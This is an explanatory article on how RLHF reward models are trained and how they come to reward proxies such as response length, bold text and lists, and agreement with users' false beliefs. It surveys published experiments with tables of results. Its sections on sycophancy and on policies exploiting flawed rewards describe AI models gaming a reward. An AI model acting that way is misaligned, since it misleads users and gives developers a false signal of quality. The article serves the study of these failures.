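# Measuring what a reward model rewards: causal effects of response attributes and proxies such as length

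## Reward models and what it means to reward an attribute

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. People cannot grade every response that a language model produces during training, so developers have them grade a sample, fit a reward model to those grades, and use its scores in place of human judgment for the rest. The language model that developers train on these scores, or whose outputs they select using them, is called the policy. When developers use the scores for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

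A reward model's score comes without an explanation. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call reward models black boxes and note that it is often unclear what they reward. If long answers get high scores, the reward model may be responding to length itself or to the thoroughness that long answers often have. The difference matters because training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score.

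### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that a labeler preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the colour comes from light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeler picks the first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments like this are often easier to collect than demonstrations written by experts.

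In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels themselves are noisy.

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry published a model of paired comparisons. Each item has a strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the form that reward models use:

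$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of winning, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

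Building the reward model takes little more than this. A developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number from its final internal state, and runs the prompt and one response through it. The textbook by Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ the loss is

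$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights most. The loss depends on the labeler's opinion only through the label, so it is the same whether the labeler liked the first sky answer for its physics, its confident tone or its slightly greater length.

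Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Preferences that come from habit can meet this condition. If labelers favor familiar formats or concise answers by default, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that tendency perfectly, and the fitted reward will include it. A close fit to the labels is therefore weak evidence that the score matches what the labelers would prefer on reflection.

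### Why a single score means nothing

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add 100 to every score and nothing changes. The same goes for any amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, because it cancels:

$$[r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about cooking and subtract 50 from every answer about tax law and still fit the preference labels equally well, because each label compares answers to the same prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain that absolute rewards are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this comparison data could determine them. Differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are identifiable, given some assumptions about how the data were generated.

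*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pre-training, reports the scores that a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave to responses in several public preference datasets. The responses that labelers rejected in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the responses that labelers chose in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. This doesn't show that the rejected responses were better, because the two datasets have different prompts. Within each dataset, the chosen responses scored higher on average, by 4.98 points in Arena Human Preference and 4.18 points in HH-RLHF, and these gaps are meaningful because each pair of responses shares a prompt.

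Preference pairs don't determine where zero falls on a reward model's scale, so developers sometimes set it by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted its scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged 0. Any rule that refers to zero then depends on an arbitrary choice. In the final training run of *Rufus-Air*, a penalty lowered the scores of over-length responses only if their raw scores were positive, so the choice of zero partly determined which long responses were penalized.

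Comparisons are restricted to a single prompt because of how people collect the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical need for this restriction and argues that comparing responses across prompts can improve label quality. Enough of these comparisons would fix the prompts' offsets relative to one another, leaving only a single shared constant undetermined.

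### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by some $f(x)$, an offset that depends only on the prompt, lead to the same optimal policy under this objective.

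A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling then fine-tunes the policy on the responses that were kept. A prompt's offset cancels when the developer picks the best response to each prompt, but not when the developer pools all the responses and keeps the top scores overall. In a worked example by Lambert with five prompts and four responses each, keeping the top five overall selects two responses from one prompt and none from another.

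The remaining use is evaluation, either to compare models or to follow one model over time. *Rufus-Air* checked the reward on held-out prompts every five training steps, with the same reward model used for training. It also reported a separate benchmark result. This is useful because if a reward model overvalues some attribute, its scores also rise on held-out prompts as the policy picks up that attribute.

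### Judges and written criteria

Some graders are language models prompted to act as judges. The developer gives the model instructions, the user's question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt used by the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, lists depth and level of detail among the things to consider, but also forbids the judge to let length influence the verdict. These instructions are in tension because adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

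A judge takes similar inputs to a scalar reward model, and developers can likewise convert its verdicts into rewards or preference labels. However, its criteria are written in plain language, so a developer can edit them without new training. A judge that compares two answers at once may also give a different verdict if their order is swapped, a problem that a scalar reward model avoids by scoring one response at a time. Generative reward models are hybrids of the two. As *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes them, they replace the layer that outputs a number with generated text, which can include a verdict and a rationale. *RRC* (2026) trained some on about 40,000 human comparisons, using the labelers' written feedback as the rationales.

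Many developers now give the grader a rubric, a list of written criteria for the prompt at hand. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such checklists as the reward in medicine and science. In the notation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $s$ is the grader's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

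In 2026, some developers use scalar reward models and others don't. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers need no learned grader for correctness. For open-ended tasks, *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes scalar reward models as the standard interface in RLHF, and *Rufus-Air* relied on one in September. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped them for tasks that are hard to verify. It uses rubrics and a generative reward model instead, with the policy itself as the judge.

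Written criteria make a grader easier to inspect, but they don't establish what it rewards. A rubric-writing template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns that a response should not be able to earn a high score through excessive length, templates or keyword stuffing. Whether a grader meets that requirement still has to be measured. In a small training run for *Autorubric* (2026) that used rubric scores as the reward, the criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria for content and facts stayed unmet. This may only mean that style is easier to learn, but we would also expect it if the grader gave points for style more readily. Reber and colleagues define their measurement method for graders that score a single response, and note that it extends easily to graders that compare two.

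### Attribute, proxy, confounder

A customer asks a shop how to return a pair of shoes. One reply thanks the customer for writing, then explains that any branch will take the shoes back within 30 days with a receipt, and that the refund takes about a week. The other reply reads "Take them back to the shop." Labelers prefer the first, which is both more polite and more complete.

An attribute is a property of a response that someone can name and vary, such as politeness or completeness. Reber and colleagues treat an attribute as a yes-or-no label on a prompt and response together, because whether a response has the attribute can depend on the prompt. For example, a recipe is helpful to someone who asks about cooking but not to someone who asks about history.

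If the shop wanted to reward complete answers, then politeness is a proxy, an attribute that is correlated with completeness but distinct from it. A reward model that responded only to politeness would still rank these two replies correctly, along with every other pair in which the more polite reply is also more complete. But it would wrongly give a high reward to a polite reply that contained no information.

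Suppose an analyst wants to know how much politeness adds to the score, and compares the average score of polite replies with that of curt ones. The polite replies also contain more information, so the difference includes whatever completeness adds to the score, and the analyst wrongly attributes that part to politeness. Completeness is a confounder, a factor that varies together with the attribute under study and also affects the score itself. If the analyst were measuring the effect of completeness instead, politeness would be the confounder. Whether an attribute is a confounder therefore depends on what the analyst is trying to measure, while whether it is a proxy depends on what the designers wanted.

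A confounder can also be something outside the text, such as who wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. The experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and they like such answers more than other people do. Jargon then looks popular in the data, but much of that popularity arises because experts were the ones judging it.

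### Three questions in one

Asking whether this reward model rewards length raises three questions. We take them in order below, because we have to establish that an effect exists before we can call it a fault.

Anyone with a set of scored responses can check whether longer ones score higher. In the three preference datasets that *Rufus-Air* examines, the chosen responses were both higher-scoring and longer on average than the rejected ones: 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 624 in Arena Human Preference, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in HH-RLHF. These figures describe only the responses in the datasets, and they would look the same if the reward model ignored length and responded only to content that takes more words to express.

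The causal effect of length is how much a response's score would change if the response were longer and otherwise the same. That longer version may not exist. The effect can be smaller or larger than the observed association between length and score. Longer responses may score higher only because better writers wrote them. Or padding may raise the score of any given answer, but length appears not to matter because the long answers in the collection come from a weak model and their many errors offset the gain from padding.

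Whether a response should score higher for having an attribute depends on what people want from the response, so no experiment on the reward model can settle it. Someone who asks for a summary wants it shorter than someone who asks for a story, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use this contrast to show that the best level of conciseness varies with the task. Adding a second sentence about the receipt to the shoe shop's one-line reply should raise its score, but adding a fifth sentence of thanks should not. If a reward model raised the score equally for both, length would have a positive effect, but only part of that effect would be justified.

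## Why preference data leave the rewarded attribute undetermined

A reward model can learn to reward a proxy even if every labeler judges carefully and honestly. Suppose labelers compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more complete one. Complete answers tend to be longer, so the chosen answer is the longer one in 90 of the pairs and the shorter one in the other 10.

Now take a scorer whose only input is which of the two answers is longer. It agrees with 90 of the 100 labels without measuring completeness at all. Its best Bradley-Terry fit gives the longer answer a 90% chance of winning, which takes a lead of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points, and its average loss is

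$$-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$$

against 0.69 for guessing. A fresh test set from the same source would have the same split of 90 to 10, so the scorer would do equally well on it.

The only evidence against length lies in the ten remaining pairs. To see what they have to do, let the scorer use both attributes, giving $a$ points to the more complete answer and $b$ points to the longer one. The chosen answer leads by $a+b$ in the ninety pairs and by $a-b$ in the ten, so the average loss is

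$$-0.9\ln\sigma(a+b)-0.1\ln\sigma(a-b)$$

Without the ten pairs, only the sum $a+b$ would affect how well a scorer fits the data. A scorer with $a=4$ and $b=0$ would fit as well as one with $a=0$ and $b=4$, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. With the ten pairs, the scorer ranks every pair correctly as long as $a$ is larger than $b$.

The model can still learn to reward length. Suppose limited training holds $a$ at 3. The loss is 0.049 if the reward for length, $b$, is zero, and it reaches its minimum of 0.029 when $b$ is about 1.2. Rewarding length lowers the loss because it increases confidence in ninety pairs and reduces it in only ten. The best $b$ never drops below 1.1, however large $a$ becomes.

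Real labels also contain mistakes, which further weakens the evidence from the ten pairs. If a reward model detects length easily and completeness poorly, a few pairs in which the shorter answer won look much like labeling errors, and the model can misrank them with only a small increase in training loss.

### Labels as the outcome of an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions under which preference data would determine which attribute is rewarded. They borrow their framework from drug trials, where a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Here the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label. Each labeler has a potential label $L(x;y,y')$ for every prompt $x$ and pair of responses $y, y'$ they could have seen, but the dataset records only the labels for those they did see.

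Three assumptions bridge the gap. *Consistency* means that the recorded label equals the labeler's potential label for the texts they saw. *Unconfoundedness* means that the texts a labeler receives are independent of that labeler's potential labels. It concerns who judges which texts, whatever the texts contain. *Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of coming up. Under these assumptions

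$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

The left side is the share of all labelers who would prefer $y$ to $y'$ if everyone saw that pair. The right side is the share who preferred $y$ among those who saw the pair. The log odds of this share give the difference in reward.

Overlap cannot hold in practice for whole texts, because almost none of the possible responses will ever appear in a dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of attributes. Some describe the prompt, such as its topic or task type, and others describe the response in its context, such as correctness, style or length. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of attributes, and an analyst can predict the label on an unseen response from labels on other responses with the same attributes.

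This works only if the set contains every attribute that influences the reward and excludes those that merely correlate with them. Nobody has such a set, so the reward model has to learn the attributes from the preference data, and it can learn to reward length or formatting instead of what people wanted.

The prompt's attributes have to stay in the set, even though any bonus that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of a comparison, because they change what the response's attributes are worth. For the contrast between summaries and stories, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model the reward for conciseness $z$ as a curve with a different peak for each task:

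$$r=-\beta_k(z-\gamma_k)^2,\qquad \beta_k>0$$

Here $k$ is the task and $\gamma_k$ is its ideal conciseness. If every summary in a dataset were short and every story long, the labels could not show how much length matters for either task.

### When two attributes nearly always occur together

Complete answers are rarely concise, and answers to questions about work tend to be formal. No amount of data can separate the effects of two attributes that always vary together, and if they only occasionally vary separately, more data helps slowly.

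Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out how slowly for a simple case. The reward is a weighted sum of two attributes, the labels contain no noise, and the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. A response that is ahead on both attributes wins whatever the (positive) weights are. Only pairs in which each response is ahead on one attribute can reveal the weights, and their share of the data is

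$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

That is 50% of pairs when $\rho=0$, 30% when $\rho=0.6$ and 14% when $\rho=0.9$. The earlier figure of ten pairs in a hundred corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

One test of this used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses with scores for several qualities. The true reward was one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and it determined the labels. The experiment fitted a small network, on top of text representations from the language model Llama 3 8B, to training sets of 15,000 pairs with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the two attributes. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training set, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs in which the two attributes favored different responses, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

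Part of that gap is unrelated to the training data. Opposed pairs are harder because an advantage on one attribute offsets a disadvantage on the other, and accuracy on them was already 4.8 points lower at zero correlation. The correlation explains the growth of the gap from 4.8 to 9.8 points. These two attributes have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so ordinary data are well within the range where this effect matters.

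### When the person who asks also judges

Developers often collect preferences from the same person who wrote the prompt. This violates unconfoundedness, as in the example of medical experts and their jargon, because that person's aims affect both which texts they see and how they judge them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much a correlation between the labeler's aim and the type of prompt harms a reward model. They used HH-RLHF, in which labelers judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to prompts that invite harmful behavior for harmlessness. An augmented version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so every pair of answers has a label for both aims. From it they built six training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the aim matched the type of prompt in 50% to 100% of pairs, depending on the set. The reward model received the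 aim as an input.

As the match rose from 50% to 100%, a plain reward model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matched test pairs and fell from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched pairs. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would see only the gain.

A redesigned model had a separate output for each aim, and a penalty discouraged its internal representation from encoding which aim a pair came with. At a 90% match, it reached 58.9% on mismatched pairs, against 55.9% for the plain model. At 100%, it reached 53.5%, slightly below the plain model, because the training data contained no mismatched pairs to learn from. Real datasets are harder still because they rarely record the judge's aim.

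### Rewards that predicted well and failed in use

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this failure. It used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers produced motions of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of motions. They fitted a reward model to the labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward for comparison.

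| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the fault lay in the reward, not the reinforcement learning. The reaching arm folded up and spun because speed and reward had a slight positive correlation in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly every training motion approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth ranked them about as well as the actual distance did. The policy kept reducing the signed difference, which carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

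Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching policy a great deal. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on. In a feeding experiment, leaving out a relevant input by preventing the reward model from observing the food cut success from 97% to 4%. The arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Accuracy on held-out pairs also didn't indicate which rewards were safe to use, since some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

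In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same color during training, so color and size were perfectly correlated. They then swapped the colors. For picking up a cube, a standard reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. When it worked from camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, which means it usually preferred the motion that picked up the smaller cube. For pushing a cube, though, the model without camera images kept 99% accuracy after the swap. When data fit two explanations equally well, which one a model learns depends on other things, such as how easily the network can extract each attribute from its inputs.

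Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task barely improved the standard methods. Adding a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", worked much better. Hwang and colleagues trained the model to predict the preference from the part of its representation aligned with the stated reason. With two tasks trained together, accuracy on picking up a cube after the swap was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting reasons. But a program wrote the reasons in this experiment, and they were always true, whereas a person who prefers long answers without noticing it would not give length as the reason.

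Language reward models show the same indeterminacy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five preference-training seeds. At the largest of the three sizes, accuracy on held-out summary comparisons was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Some of those disagreements may be near-ties, but models with a different pretraining seed also gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than the model that chose them. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from the original data.

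Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the models shared, including high scores for wordy replies that did not address the request. These errors are more likely to come from something the models have in common, such as a skew in their labels, because chance differences between models can't explain a shared error.

### How a small skew in the labels grows

A very small amount of skewed data can shift a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every pair with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added back a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers per format, with the answers in each pair differing only in that format.

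| Share of added pairs | Bold answer scores higher | List answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest of these additions is at most about 500 pairs. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so nothing else can explain the label, and because the filtered dataset has no pairs with the opposite preference. The percentages measure how often the formatted answer scored higher, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent bonus for bold text would be enough to produce 88%.

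Training a policy on these scores increased the skew further. The starting model already used a lot of bold text and many lists, and it used more of both after training with any of the reward models, including the one trained without formatted pairs. Methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training increased the formatting most.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how preference labels determine reward scores for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, can show whether agreement earns a reward. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair.

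Because the average is over log odds, answers that win most comparisons can still have the lower average score. Suppose agreeing answers have a 60% chance of beating each of nine corrections, but only a 1% chance of beating a tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score.

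Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or pressed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N sampling chose agreement more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, increasingly favoring whichever type of answer already scored higher on average.

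### Tastes, collection and inheritance

A bias in the scores can come from what annotators like, how researchers collected the data, or the language model that developers turned into a reward model. The source matters because collecting more of the same data corrects only the bias that comes from the language model.

Annotators' choices also reflect preferences for qualities that researchers didn't ask them to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a 2026 paper on stated preferences and ratings, reviews evidence that people overrate the factual accuracy of assertive answers and prefer answers that agree with the user. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 favored bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 usually favored them more strongly, and unlike people, it also favored emojis and links. These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where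 GPT-4 had rated specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so the question a judge is asked may change how much such preferences affect the label.

Raters could prefer agreement because they like answers that feel supportive or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If shared beliefs are an important cause, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

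Using many labelers helps separate their tastes from the wanted attributes only if those tastes differ. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that differences between labelers can be used to isolate the wanted attributes, under assumptions that include every labeler responding to all of the wanted attributes and no unwanted attribute influencing every labeler. The second assumption would fail if length were an unwanted attribute and every labeler preferred long answers.

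Accidents of data collection don't reflect anyone's preference. The training motions in the feeding experiment came from one side, but nobody liked negative numbers. Preference datasets also differ widely in what they allow a reward model to learn. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for comparing such datasets, gives bold and italic text a relevance of 0.60 in general data from chat arenas, where users vote between two models' answers, but 0.31 in MultiPref and 0.02 in PRISM, which concentrates on value-laden topics. The toolkit's creators think differences in subject matter probably explain such gaps. If two answers in a dataset rarely differ in their use of bold text, the labels do little to constrain how the reward model scores it, and more data from the same source will not change that.

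When preference labels don't determine which attribute is rewarded, the base model can influence what the reward model favors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten public reward models to score single-word answers to prompts such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Meta's Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

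These public models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own on both bases with identical preference data and settings. The same difference appeared. It was widest at the start of training, and the Llama and Gemma versions came close together only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs. That amount did not close the gap between either of them and a version built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. One-word answers are far from ordinary use, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related bias with full responses. Reward models slightly favored text from their own base model or its relatives, even after accounting for the preference data used in training.

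## Correlation between response length and reward

Of the proxies that a reward model might learn from preference data, length is the easiest to check, because a program can count tokens. The simplest check is the naive estimate, which is the average reward of responses that have an attribute minus the average reward of those that lack it. Length is a quantity, so an analyst first has to choose a cut-off, say 100 tokens, and then compares the averages on either side:

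$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\bar r_{\text{long}}-\bar r_{\text{short}}$$

The answer comes in points of reward and changes with the cut-off. A correlation needs no cut-off. Writing $\ell$ for length and $r$ for reward, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\ell,r)}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)\,\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

The Pearson correlation between length and reward runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores follow a straight line in length, regardless of the line's slope. A reward model that added 0.01 points per hundred words and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1. Another might add a full point per hundred words and have a correlation of only 0.3, because it also responds strongly to accuracy and tone. Some studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces lengths and scores with their ranks and so detects any consistent rise, whether straight or curved.

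Both measures can mislead when an analyst pools responses to different prompts. Suppose three answers to a factual question have 20, 40 and 60 tokens and score 3, 2 and 1. Three answers to an essay prompt have 200, 220 and 240 tokens and score 8, 7 and 6. Across all six answers, the naive estimate is +5 points and the correlation is 0.88, but on each prompt shorter answers score higher.

Both measures also depend on each prompt's arbitrary offset. If every answer to the factual question scored 5 points more, the naive estimate would be 0 and the pooled correlation would be −0.18. Correlations among responses to the same prompt avoid this problem. They are also more relevant to training, which can change the length of a policy's answers but not the prompts it receives.

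### Length in early RLHF

The best-known evidence on length comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies based on Meta's Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, using three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD consists of synthetic conversations in which a language model wrote the worse response under instructions to be, for example, unhelpful.

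| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after reinforcement learning | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

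The labels favor longer responses only slightly, but the reward model's scores follow length closely. They follow it most closely on WebGPT, where the labels are the least skewed. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. Where it was confident, it usually favored the longer response, including on most of the pairs it confidently ranked wrong. Its accuracy on held-out WebGPT pairs was only 61.5%, so it had apparently learned little else that could affect its scores as much as length.

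The last three rows of the table come from a comparison within length bands. Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after reinforcement learning into bands 20 tokens wide, computed the gain in average reward inside each band, and averaged these gains:

$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a policy improved its answers without lengthening them, the whole gain in reward would appear within the bands. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain appeared there. The figure for Stack is higher at least partly because the starting model's answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

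The comparison is fragile on WebGPT and Stack because few length bands contained many responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept lengths before and after training much closer on WebGPT. The shares not due to length were then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so the broad pattern held.

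"Not due to length" can be a misleading name for this quantity, though. Suppose a reward model counts relevant facts and ignores length, and a policy learns to add one more fact, which takes 30 tokens. Every improved answer moves up at least one band, so the band comparison would wrongly attribute most or all of the gain to length.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length $L$:

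$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the starting model's average. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

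Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these annotators may have a length bias, but another result suggests that this bias is not the whole explanation. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers on WebGPT averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, too, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than the length-only policy's and did worse. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

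The result is therefore more informative about the evaluation than about the learned reward model. A crude reward could produce most of the measured improvement, so the improvement was poor evidence that the learned reward had captured anything deeper. The result does not show how strongly the learned reward favored length, because the policy was trained without that reward.

### Balancing the data

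If reward models learn to reward length because preferred responses tend to be longer, removing that imbalance from the training data should reduce the effect. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until, at every size of length difference, the longer response was preferred half the time.

| | Accuracy before and after balancing | Length correlation before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|
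| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model also lost nearly all of its accuracy. The best outcome was on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, even though longer responses no longer won more often in the training data. Singhal and colleagues take this to mean that the bias is hard to eliminate, but the correlation would also persist if the longer samples contained more of what the labels reward.

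Another change to the data, which did not take length into account, added pairs in which even a rejected response to the prompt was labeled better than a good response to a different prompt, so only relevance could explain the label. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Part of the original correlation therefore seems to have arisen because the model had too little else to learn from the original data.

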